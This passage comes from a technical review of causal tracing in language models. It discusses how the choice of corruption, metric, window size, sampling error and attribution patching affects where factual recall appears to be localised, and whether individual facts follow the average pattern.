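The fitted constant made the late site much sharper, with larger effects in layers 30 to 34 and almost none in the middle layers, but it made the early site less sharp. Restoring the MLP outputs at the last subject token alone recovered 57% as much as restoring them at every subject token when the corruption was noise, but only 32% as much when it was the constant. Li and Janson take this as some evidence that the last subject token is not a uniquely important early site, because earlier subject tokens seem to contribute more than the original averages suggested.

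However, they fitted the constant to make the answer as probable as possible after restoring the component under test. This limits spoofing, but it also means they measured each component against the corruption that suited it best, whereas Meng and colleagues used the same kind of noise for every component.

### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

The choice of metric can change which components appear to matter, even with the same prompts and the same corruption. Besides probability and the logit difference, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole output with its output in the clean run:

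$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_v P_{\text{clean}}(v)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(v)}{P(v)}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two outputs are identical. A component's effect is how much restoring it reduces the divergence.

Suppose a model knows only three words, "Seattle", "Portland" and "the". Their logits are 4, 1 and 0 in the clean run, and 0, 1 and 2 in the corrupted run. Three components change the corrupted logits in different ways when restored. The last three columns give each component's fractional effect under each metric:

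| Component | Change to the logits | Probability of "Seattle" | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Seattle" and "Portland" both +2 | 14% | 0% | 40% |
| B | "Portland" −2 | 3% | 50% | 7% |
| C | "Seattle" +2 | 39% | 50% | 69% |

Component A makes the model more likely to name a city but doesn't help it choose the right one. Component B rules out Portland but hardly makes "Seattle" more likely, because most of the probability goes to "the". Probability and KL divergence rank A above B, and the logit difference reverses that order. All three measurements are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the researcher is studying how the model comes to name a city or how it picks Seattle over Portland.

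Zhang and Nanda found that the metric also affects which tokens seem important in GPT-2 XL. They restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers, added up the effects over all layers, and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

| | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With either corruption, the last subject token stands out more when effects are measured by probability than by logit difference. With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens have the larger total. The original choice of probability therefore made the early site look more concentrated at one token. Replacement lowers the peak across layers compared with noise, but under both metrics it makes the last subject token stand out more from the tokens before it.

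Probability is not linear in the logits, so it can exaggerate some effects. When Heimersheim and Nanda traced an Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-2 Medium, the logit difference rose modestly around layer 17, but the probability jumped. A sharp peak in probability may reflect a more gradual change in the logits.

Zhang and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can mislead too. Replacing the subject usually makes the corrupted run favour the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model can make that answer less likely, which improves the logit difference without restoring any knowledge. Noise doesn't supply a natural wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda took one from the other prompt in each pair, while Lu and colleagues used the false object listed in CounterFact.

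Lu and colleagues also checked for this problem. Restoring one expert in Qwen3 raised the logit difference by an average of 0.463, of which 0.394 came from a higher logit for the true object and only 0.069 from a lower logit for the false one. Inserting the same expert's contribution from a different fact lowered the logit difference by 0.032. The expert's effect was therefore specific to the fact and did not come from general damage to the model.

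In the same experiment, restoring the expert made the true object more probable on 67.2% of the prompts but never made it the top token. Lu and colleagues would have found no effect if they had measured only accuracy.

### Components that hurt the answer

A probability can't fall below zero, which limits how harmful a component can appear. If the right answer has a probability of $P_*[o]$ in the corrupted run, then

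$$\mathrm{IE} \;\ge\; -P_*[o]$$

In the Space Needle prompt, the corrupted run gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.001. Restoring a state could therefore have an indirect effect as high as 0.999 but no lower than −0.001, however strongly that state suppressed "Seattle".

Zhang and Nanda saw the consequences in the name task, where earlier researchers had identified two heads that work against the right name. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they replaced the repeated name, the right name's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no average effect could be lower than −0.03. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was −0.027, and one of the two heads scored −0.022. They therefore missed it using probability, but detected it using either the logit difference or the KL divergence. With noise,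 the corrupted probability was 0.13, so average effects could be as low as −0.13, and they detected both heads.

Replacing all the names in the prompt reduced the correct name's probability to 0.0005. The logit difference still revealed both harmful heads, but probability now revealed neither.

This limit also affects averages over facts. Suppose restoring a component raises the right answer's logit on half the facts and lowers it by the same amount on the other half. If the corrupted probabilities are low, the gains in probability will be larger than the losses, so the average indirect effect will be positive and the component will seem helpful overall, even though its average effect on the logit is zero.

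### The width of the window

A wider window raises the curve even if each layer acts independently. If ten neighbouring layers each had an effect of 0.01 and the effects added up, a window of three layers would show 0.03 and a window of ten 0.10. Peak heights from studies with different windows are therefore not comparable.

Restoring several layers together also adds the joint effect described earlier. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, restoring single MLP layers in GPT-2 XL produced only a weak peak, at layer 15. Zhang and Nanda found that the peak effect of restoring a window was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects, across metrics, corruptions and window sizes. Since they saw this with the logit difference too, the nonlinearity of probability can't be the only reason the window's effect exceeds that sum. They recommend trying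 single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

The choice of corruption can affect whether single layers have visible effects. With the fitted constant, Li and Janson found that attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% of the lost probability at the last token, far more than any other layer. A window covering layers 30 to 34 combines these three with the two less important layers between them. With noise, windows of nine attention layers had slightly positive effects at the subject's tokens from layer 0 to layer 30. With the constant, the large effects there were confined to layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 30.

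The choice of metric and token may also matter. Lu and colleagues used noise but measured the logit difference at the last token, and they saw clear effects from single layers. In Qwen3, the effect was much larger at layer 44 (0.90) than at the next highest layer, 42 (0.59). In Mixtral, the effects at layers 21 (0.50) and 19 (0.46) were nearly equal. A wide window would have hidden this contrast between a sharp peak and a broad one.

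Using a window also assumes that the layers which work together are adjacent. Hochman and colleagues' work on how many layers a fact needs gives reason to doubt this, since the minimal sets they found often skipped layers. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) drops the assumption and treats tracing as a search for the best set of components to change together. Ordinary tracing is the special case in which the set has one component. The search is difficult because there are about 6.5 billion ways to choose ten of GPT-2 XL's 48 MLP modules, of which only 39 are runs of consecutive layers.

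## How precise is an average taken over a finite sample?

An average over a sample of facts has sampling error even when the corruption, metric and window are fixed. With 1,000 prompts, it can be precise to within a point or two. It is less precise if many of the prompts are closely related, and biased if researchers report only the highest peak or replace exact effects with quick approximations.

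### The spread of facts and the precision of their mean

The standard deviation, $s$, measures how far the effects on individual facts typically lie from their mean. The standard error measures how far the mean of a sample typically lies from the mean of the whole population. For $n$ independent facts,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% confidence interval} \approx \text{mean} \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$$

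Suppose the effects of restoring a hidden state have a mean of 8.7 percentage points and a standard deviation of 20. With 1,000 facts, the standard error is 0.63 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 1.2 points either way, from 7.5 to 9.9. The effects on individual facts may still be far from the mean. For example, restoring the state would produce roughly this mean and standard deviation if it added 55 points on 16% of facts and did nothing on the rest. Tracing 10,000 facts would narrow the interval to 0.4 points either way, but the individual effects would be as spread out as before.

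With ten draws of noise per prompt, Meng and colleagues had 10,000 measurements but still only 1,000 facts. If the true effects vary between facts with standard deviation $s_f$, and repeated draws on one fact vary with standard deviation $s_\epsilon$, then $K$ draws per fact give

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{s_f^2}{n} + \frac{s_\epsilon^2}{nK}$$

If the standard deviation were 20 points across facts and 10 points across draws for the same fact, the standard error of an average over 1,000 facts would be 0.71 points with one draw per fact and 0.64 with ten. The extra draws help only a little because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of facts. Treating all 10,000 measurements as independent would give 0.22, about a third of the correct value.

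Meng and colleagues plotted 95% confidence intervals around their averages for GPT-2 XL and concluded that the peaks at both sites differ significantly from the effects elsewhere. This is plausible because the gaps are large. At the last subject token, the peak effects of MLP and attention windows differ by 5 points, about four times the 1.2-point margin in the example. But the interval around a peak can be narrow even when a large minority of facts, or even a majority, have no such peak.

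Researchers can also estimate the error of a mean by bootstrapping. They draw $n$ prompts from their sample with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all, and recompute the average. They repeat this thousands of times and take the range containing the middle 95% of the averages.

A 95% interval misses the true mean about one time in twenty. Grouping tokens by role gives 288 averages for each kind of component in GPT-2 XL, so about 14 of their intervals would miss even if every assumption held. The Bonferroni correction makes such misses rarer by dividing the permitted 5% error rate among the comparisons. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) applies it to 12 comparisons involving facts, so each interval covers the middle 99.58% of the bootstrap results instead of 95%. For 288 averages, the correction would widen the margin in the example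 from 1.2 to about 2.4 points.

### Prompts that share a relation

The standard error formula assumes that the facts are independent, but two prompts about headquarters share a relation, often share a template, and both have places as answers. If a component matters more for headquarters than for sports, a second headquarters prompt partly repeats the information in the first.

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the effects on two facts from the same group, and suppose that every group has $m$ facts. The sum of one group's effects has variance $ms^2 + m(m-1)\rho s^2$, where the second term comes from the pairs of related facts. Dividing by $m^2$ and averaging over the groups gives

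$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{s^2}{n}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. For 20 relations with 50 prompts each and a correlation of 0.1 (all illustrative numbers), it is $1 + 49 \times 0.1 = 5.9$. The 1,000 prompts then count as about 170 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 1.2 to 3.0 points. Even a weak correlation has a large effect because each prompt is correlated with the 49 others for the same relation.

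Adding more prompts about the same 20 relations would barely help, because any number of them would be equivalent to at most $20 / 0.1 = 200$ independent prompts. CounterFact has roughly 34 relations, so at the same correlation its limit would be about 340.

This penalty depends on what the researcher wants to claim. If the claim is about only those 20 relations, the differences between them are not sampling error, and more prompts per relation make the average more precise. If the claim is about factual recall in general, the 20 relations are themselves a small sample.

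Researchers can account for related prompts by bootstrapping whole groups instead of single prompts. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) does this in a study of language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Its 6,000 test answers come from 20 secret words, with 300 answers per word, and all the answers for one word involve the same target model. One analysis therefore resamples the 20 words and keeps each word's answers together. Another resamples the words and two sets of shared prompts at the same time. A study of facts could resample relations and templates in the same way.

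### Picking the highest average

Researchers often compute the average effect at every layer, pick the layer with the largest one and report its height. On average, this overstates the true maximum. Let $c^*$ be the layer whose true average is highest. The highest estimate in the sample is at least as high as the estimate for $c^*$, so taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_c \widehat{\mathrm{AIE}}(c)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathrm{AIE}(c^*)$$

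For example, suppose that all 48 layers have a true average effect of 5 points and that their estimates have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.63 points. The highest estimate would then be about 6.4 points on average. With 100 facts per model, as in Choe and colleagues' comparison, the standard error would be 2 points and the highest estimate about 9.5. Real errors are correlated across neighbouring layers, which reduces this upward bias in the highest estimate. The bias is also small if one layer clearly stands out. It is largest when many layers are nearly tied, and small errors can then also change which layer appears to be the peak.

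A bootstrap doesn't capture uncertainty about which layer to select if researchers choose the layer once and then resample only its effects. The intervals in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* also omit selection uncertainty, because they are explicitly conditional on the selected components. Repeating the search in every resample would show how often the peak moves to a different layer.

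A more direct solution is to split the facts into two sets, choose the layer on a discovery set and measure its effect on a validation set. The errors in the validation set played no part in the choice, so the estimate for the chosen layer is unbiased. An even split makes the interval about 1.4 times as wide as it would be with all the facts. The chosen layer may not be the best one. Lu and colleagues, who split their facts this way, chose layer 19 in Mixtral, but layer 21 did slightly better on the validation set. If both sets contain the same relations, the validation set also can't show whether the result extends to new relations.

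### Attribution patching

Exact tracing needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. This is expensive for researchers who study connections between components, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. They often use a cheap approximation called attribution patching instead. They run the model on the clean and corrupted prompts, then use a single backward pass to compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's score changes with each activation. If $a$ is an activation, $\delta$ the change that patching would make to it and $M$ the score, the exact effect $\Delta$ and its approximation $\hat\Delta$ are

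$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The approximation assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate, so it works well for small changes but can be far off for large ones. In an earlier example, restoring two activations raised the logit of "Seattle" by 6 and its probability from 0.001 to about 0.29. The approximation gives a gain of only $6 \times 0.001 \times 0.999$, or about 0.006. Using the logit as the score would make the approximation exact in this example. However, most activations reach the logits through later attention and MLP modules, which are also nonlinear.

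To find out where the errors come from, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expanded the exact effect one term further:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, which describes its curvature. Some earlier corrections used only the curvature of the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that, across three model families, the curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times as large as this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. The error therefore comes mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the change.

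An extra backward pass provided an estimate of the missing term. The size of this term relative to $\hat\Delta$ also served as a reliability score, used to flag the components that most needed correcting. In GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

That result came from the task of choosing between two names. Attribution patching did much worse on facts:

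| | Names | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the five components with the largest exact effects | 15–22% | 42–69% |
| The same error after a five-step correction | 3–18% | 32–64% |
| Share of the five most important attention heads identified without correction | 78–88% | 31–47% |

The errors are percentages of the range of exact effects, and each range covers several models. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because Zhang and Wang swapped names in one task and inserted a random token in the other. Still, a study of factual recall that relies on attribution patching alone could easily miss most of the attention heads that matter.

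Averaging over more prompts removes these errors only if they are sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's errors tend to recur from prompt to prompt, and that the errors left after averaging mostly share one sign. If $b$ is the average error of the approximation and $s$ the standard deviation of the approximate effects, the expected squared error of the mean over $n$ independent prompts is

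$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

A larger sample reduces only the second term, so the confidence interval can become very narrow around the wrong value.

Errors that recur across prompts can be predicted. Zhang and colleagues measured exact effects on some calibration prompts, calculated the average error in each component's approximate effects, and used it to correct the averages for other prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in attention heads' average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. But on the names task in one of these models, it increased the error by 52%, probably because of selection bias. They had measured exact effects where the approximate ones were largest, and a component's errors on those prompts may not be typical of its errors on others.

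### How much a circuit changes with the sample

Researchers looking for a circuit usually approximate the effect of every connection on every prompt, average the results and keep the connections with the highest scores. Méloux and colleagues tested how stable the resulting circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters. They used the names task, a grammar task that requires a singular or plural verb, and a number task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt.

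They began with exact effects, which they computed only in GPT-2 small because these require so much computation. (One passage of the paper mentions only the names task here, but the plots and the limitations discussion cover both names and years.) For each connection, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of its effects across prompts divided by the absolute value of their mean. It was often close to 0.5 for exact effects and often above 1 for the gradient approximations.

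Méloux and colleagues infer that a component's causal effect is "a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property". Exact effects really do differ between prompts, but this doesn't make their mean imprecise. With a coefficient of variation of 0.5, the standard error over 100 independent prompts is only 5% of the mean, and with a coefficient of 1 it is 10%. Problems arise when researchers apply a cutoff to many similar scores. Suppose two connections have true mean effects of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If their errors are independent, a sample of 100 prompts will rank them in the wrong order about 24% of the time, and if the circuit has room for only one more connection, researchers will then include the wrong one.

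To see how often such changes occur, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.561 across eight combinations of model and task. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. The averages for single combinations ranged from 0.33 to 1.00, but the 1.00 came from GPT-2 small on the grammar task, where the circuit had only one connection. The other seven combinations average about 0.50.

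Circuits overlapped more when Méloux and colleagues generated new datasets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799) than when they used bootstrap samples. They suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. But bootstrap samples should vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size and kind, so the datasets probably differed in some other way too. The paraphrasing test also left out the grammar task.

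Changing the analysis settings could remove nearly all of the overlap between circuits. For the years task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, taking the median of the scores instead of their sum, and inserting corrupted activations instead of average ones, produced a circuit whose Jaccard index with the reference circuit was 0.086. On the names task, a different gradient method gave an index of 0.071. Both figures are low partly because the circuits are small and unequal in size. The index of 0.086 corresponds to three shared connections between circuits of 10 and 28, and the highest possible index for circuits of those sizes is 0.36. The index of 0.071 corresponds to one shared connection between circuits of six and nine, both of which described the model poorly, disagreeing with it on 69% of prompts.

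Varying many settings at once did not make the results arbitrary. Across 330 circuits for the years task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared, and the most common one appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. All the other connections were left out of every circuit, and the Jaccard index does not count this agreement. Longer lists can also be more stable, as Haklay and colleagues found when they ranked connections on different subsets of the data.

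In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts to GPT-2 small with Gaussian noise at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The overlap between circuits was most variable, relative to its mean, at an amplitude of about 0.2. They argue that changing the noise level changes the question, since different components may respond to small and large disturbances. Collecting more prompts would not remove disagreement that comes from the noise level. They recommend repeating an analysis at several noise levels.

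They also suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They describe this threshold as tentative. In their own bootstrap experiment, only the circuit with a single connection passed.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested circuits from only one family of gradient methods, and their three tasks follow fairly strict rules. The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so the circuits could share a stable core even if their other connections vary. Some of the instability may also come from small samples or approximation errors, so it doesn't prove that the model has no unique circuit.

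### Resampling on factual recall

These tests of circuit stability used grammar, name and number tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about factual recall. Causal tracing may also be more stable, because Meng and colleagues averaged exact effects over a few hundred groups of activations and applied no cutoff. The remaining sources of error are the choice of facts and relations, and the selection of the peak.

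Lu and colleagues come closer to a resampling test on facts. They split the 256 facts for Qwen3 into discovery and validation sets in five ways and tried five minimums for how often an expert had to be active. All 25 combinations led to the same expert in layer 44, as did five more runs that each left out a different group of relations. The expert's advantage over other active experts also held up when they resampled whole relations. The 25 combinations reused the same facts, so they are not independent confirmations. The tests also concern one expert at the last token of the prompt, so it remains unclear how far the peak at the last subject token would move between samples of facts.

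## Do individual facts follow the average pattern?

Some facts follow the average pattern closely. Others have their largest effect at a different word, or no clear peak anywhere in the subject's name. Meng and colleagues published traces of both kinds in their appendix but did not say how many of their 1,000 facts fit the pattern.

### Facts with a different decisive word

Two of the traces, both for Microsoft products, show different patterns. When GPT-2 XL names the developer of NTFS, a file system, the MLP outputs at the last letter of the name are decisive, as the average would suggest. In a very similar prompt about Windows Media Player, the decisive word is "Windows", and the last words of the name matter little. Some of the information also seems to pass through attention at "Media". Both prompts have the same answer, so the answer can't explain the difference.

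Two more traces depart from the average. The prediction that Mitsubishi Electric is headquartered in Tokyo depends on "Mitsubishi", and restoring the state at "Electric" makes the right answer less probable. The decisive word for predicting where Madame de Montesson died is "Madame".

In all three exceptions, one word may be enough to suggest the answer. "Windows" suggests Microsoft, other Mitsubishi companies have their headquarters in Tokyo, and a French title makes Paris a likely place of death. If one word is enough, the model may not have to combine the whole name before it answers.

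Grouping tokens by role hides such cases. "Windows" counts as a first subject token, so its large effect is averaged with the small effects that most other facts have at that position. "Player" slightly lowers the average for the last subject token. Neither change would be visible in an average over 1,000 facts.

In another trace, no window of MLP outputs within the subject's name is decisive. The prompt is about which instrument a musician plays, and the model seems to predict the piano from the word "performing". Meng and colleagues call this a typical low-confidence trace. Park and Jo also note that localisation tends to be sharper for facts the model predicts with high confidence.

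Meng and colleagues also severed the MLP modules on individual prompts. Five of the eight examples matched the average, in which only states from low layers depend on the later MLP modules. The three exceptions were Mitsubishi Electric, Madame de Montesson, and a fact with only a weak effect at the last subject token and no other dominant token in the name. The researchers picked the examples to illustrate each kind, so they can't be used to estimate how common exceptions are.

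### What the gaps between peaks show

The appendix also gives some evidence about all 1,000 facts. For each fact, Meng and colleagues found the restoration that made the right answer most probable, then averaged these maximum probabilities. The results were higher than the peaks of the average curves:

| Restored activations | Average of individual peaks | Peak of the average | Gap (percentage points) |
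|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state, last subject token | 19.5% | 15.0% | 4.5 |
| Ten MLP outputs | 23.6% | 15.0% | 8.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | 19.4% | 16.5% | 2.9 |

These are probabilities, not effects, so they include the 8.47% that remained in the corrupted run. Choosing the best MLP window separately for each fact recovered about 82% of the average loss, while using the best single window for all facts recovered about 35%.

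The three gaps measure different things. For hidden states, the maximum covers only the layers at the last subject token. For Mitsubishi Electric, that means the best result at "Electric", even if "Mitsubishi" would recover more, so the gap leaves out differences between facts in which word has the largest effect. For attention, the maximum covers every token and layer, and the description of the MLP figure suggests that the same is true for MLPs. If so, the larger MLP gap is a hint that the best MLP window varies more from fact to fact than the best attention window.

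Even for hidden states, the size of the gap doesn't show how many layers apart the peaks are. Suppose that every fact's curve has the same shape near its peak. Let $l_i$ be the peak layer for fact $i$, $M_i$ the height of the peak and $c$ a number that sets how steeply the curve falls away:

$$\mathrm{IE}_i(l) \approx M_i - c\,(l-l_i)^2$$

Averaging over the facts gives

$$\overline{\mathrm{IE}}(l) \approx \bar{M} - c\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(l_i) + (l-\bar{l}\,)^2\big]$$

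The averaged curve is highest at the mean peak layer $\bar{l}$, where it is $c\,\mathrm{Var}(l_i)$ below the average height of the individual peaks. A gap of 4.5 points can therefore come from flat curves with widely scattered peaks or from steep curves with closely grouped peaks. If a typical curve falls by 2 points five layers from its peak, the peak layers have a standard deviation of 7.5 layers. If it falls by 8 points, the standard deviation is about 3.8 layers.

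If the higher of the paper's two figures for layer 15 is right, the gap for hidden states is only about 2.3 points.

Random error could produce some of the gap as well. Suppose a fact has ten equally good layers, and each measurement still has an independent error of 3 points after ten draws of noise. The highest of the ten would be about 4.6 points too high on average, enough to explain the whole gap without any scatter. The real bias is probably smaller, since errors at neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together. The gaps are compatible with considerable scatter but don't establish it. Recording each fact's peak layer is a more direct test, and Hase and colleagues did this for 652 facts in GPT-J.

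### Facts compared with grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, repeated the original tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL. On average, MLP modules were again important at the early site and attention at the late site, but MLP modules also had a weaker effect at the late site. One of Meng and colleagues' own examples of a typical trace has MLP effects at both sites, and Niu and colleagues argue from the average that this example is not a negligible anomaly. They conclude that the pattern is less stable than Meng and colleagues had supposed.

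They say that many factual traces lack a clear division between the sites, but they don't give a number. We can't work it out from the average, because a weak average late effect could come from small effects on most facts or large effects on a few.

Niu and colleagues then traced grammatical agreement with the same settings. In "Tracy praises those lucky guys", for example, the plural "those" requires "guys" instead of "guy". For this kind of agreement, the division into an early MLP site and a late attention site disappeared. For subject-verb agreement, the order found for facts was reversed, with the MLP effects strongest at layers 30 to 35, after the attention effects at around layer 25.

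Niu and colleagues use these results to argue against a special mechanism for facts, since factual traces sometimes lack the division too. The results also support the original finding in one respect. An early MLP peak would reveal little about facts if causal tracing produced one on every task, and here it did not produce one. However, the layout of the sentence could account for part of the difference, because "those" is a single word rather than a name the model must piece together, and only one word separates it from the answer.

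### One fact in different words

If a trace shows where a model keeps a fact, rewording the prompt should not move the peak much. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, tried this in GPT-2 XL while demonstrating a graphical tool for inspecting and editing models:

| Prompt | Peak layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
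| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

A third wording of the Space Needle prompt also peaked at layer 14. Benz and colleagues conclude that causal tracing may not be suitable for assigning a fact to a single layer.

The first and third Eiffel Tower prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so their clean hidden states at the subject are identical. If both peaks are at the subject's tokens, the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 must come from how later tokens use those states or from the noise, not from a difference in how the model processed the name.

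This demonstration uses only six wordings of two facts. Benz and colleagues say that further facts behaved similarly, but they give no figures for them and no estimate of how much a peak moves when only the noise changes. They also observed that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model, and they call for deeper investigation before anyone draws firm conclusions.

*Knowledge Localization* (2024) ran a broader test with a different method. It examined "knowledge neurons", individual MLP neurons that a search procedure links to a fact. If each fact had its own neurons, the search should find the same ones however the fact is worded. For a substantial share of facts, it found different neurons for different wordings. This happened with every search procedure tested, and across several language models and relations, so a flaw in one procedure is unlikely to explain it. But two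 wordings can involve different neurons in the same layer, so this result doesn't show that causal traces would peak at different layers.

### Is the variation signal or noise?

Traces could differ because the model reaches its answers in different ways or because of the measurement. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found both sources of variation in circuits for grammar, names and numbers (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*).

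They first drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same pool and searched for a circuit in each. A new scoring method, which follows more closely how each activation changes between the corrupted and clean inputs, produced circuits that overlapped at least as much as those from the standard method. Both methods used the same model and data, so the extra disagreement under the standard method was noise.

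Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Random error would not sort prompts by template, so this variation seems to reflect real differences between circuits. An average over both groups could therefore describe a circuit that the model uses for neither.

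A third kind of variation was mostly an artefact of the score. Some circuits reproduced the model's behaviour well on average but had very poor scores on individual prompts. The score divides the circuit's response to a change in the input by the full model's response, so it can become extreme when the full model barely responds. Fractional effects in causal tracing have the same weakness.

Even when two facts really do differ in location, the model may process them by the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models in the open Pythia family, for a task that involves copying a token from earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but a circuit found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a core of connections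 shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these models, the tests detected circuits that differed in function as well as structure. But their main result is about connections between components, and they did not test whether the models used different token positions. The result therefore doesn't settle whether "Mitsubishi" and "Electric" play interchangeable roles.

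Researchers could run a similar transfer test on the Eiffel Tower prompts by taking the best layers for each wording and restoring them on the other two. If restoring layer 16 recovered nearly as much as restoring layer 20 on the third prompt, the difference between the two peaks would hardly matter.

The best evidence that single traces of factual prompts contain signal comes from Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*. They gave GPT-2 XL invented paragraphs that contradicted facts it knew, such as one describing Apple's iOS 8 as a Nintendo product. The model answered from the paragraph only some of the time, and they tried to identify those cases from the traces alone.

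They corrupted the subject by replacing its tokens with a special non-text token, then restored one token at a time across all layers. This gave 18 numbers per prompt, which were the effects of hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs in each of six groups of tokens. They trained a classifier on these numbers, using 80% of a balanced set of 4,000 answers. It classified 92.8% of the remaining answers correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing.

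The clean and corrupted probabilities contain some of this information. In an earlier version of the paper, Monea and colleagues report that a classifier given only those probabilities reached 76.3%, so the effects of restoring activations added about 16 points. The most useful input was the MLP effect at the last subject token, which tended to be large when the model did not follow the paragraph.

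Single traces therefore can't be mostly noise, at least when researchers combine the layers. But Monea and colleagues restored every layer at once, so their result doesn't show whether a peak at layer 12 differs meaningfully from one at layer 16. Answering from a paragraph also differs from ordinary recall more than recalling a fact about NTFS differs from recalling one about Windows Media Player. If the model followed the paragraphs more often for some relations than for others, the classifier may have partly learned to recognise the relation.

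### What an average can still describe

An average can be accurate and useful without describing every fact. The averages for GPT-2 XL already include exceptions such as Mitsubishi Electric, so these exceptions don't make them wrong. Averaging also protects against reading too much into one example. A researcher who had traced only Windows Media Player might have concluded that models retrieve facts at the first word of a name.

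The peaks for individual facts fall in different places, so averaging flattens them. The individual peaks are therefore better evidence of how much MLP outputs can recover on a typical fact, though the average curve better indicates where those outputs tend to matter.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP modules could store a given fact, so facts whose effects peak at different layers, such as 12, 16 and 20, fit their hypothesis reasonably well. Facts for which the first word of the subject's name is decisive fit less well, because the hypothesis places recall at the subject's last token. The hypothesis could still describe the usual route to an answer if such facts are rare, but it describes only one of several routes if they are common. The average doesn't show how common they are. It would help to report the share of facts whose largest effect within the name is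 at the last token.

Averages can also show that there is no common pattern. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports the mean and variance of causal traces for prompts that ask a model directly for the current year. No layer or token position was consistently important across four types of prompt. The paper presents this as evidence that the models have no stable pathway for this answer. By contrast, the early site appeared in the averages for several GPT models of different sizes.

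## Can one average mix different ways of reaching the answer?

An average can show a clear peak even when most of its prompts have no such peak. A correct answer can come from recall, a guess or a cue in the prompt, and researchers who keep every correct answer average the results for all of these together. If GPT-2 XL completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have stored the fact, or it may only associate Swedish-sounding names with Sweden. Saynova and colleagues distinguished such cases and traced each kind separately.

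### Four types of completion

They devised a procedure called PRISM (unrelated to the *PRISM Edit* paper), which collects examples of four types of completion:

| Type | Selection | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | Well-known subject; correct answer that is stable across wordings; no shortcut detected | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |
| Heuristics | Invented subject; answer that is stable across wordings; one kind of shortcut detected | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
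| Guesswork | Obscure subject; answer that appears for only one wording | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (the right answer is Berlin) |
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentence that does not continue with a name or number | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |

An answer counted as stable if it was among the model's three most probable predictions for at least five wordings of the same question. Wikipedia page views were the measure of how well known a subject was.

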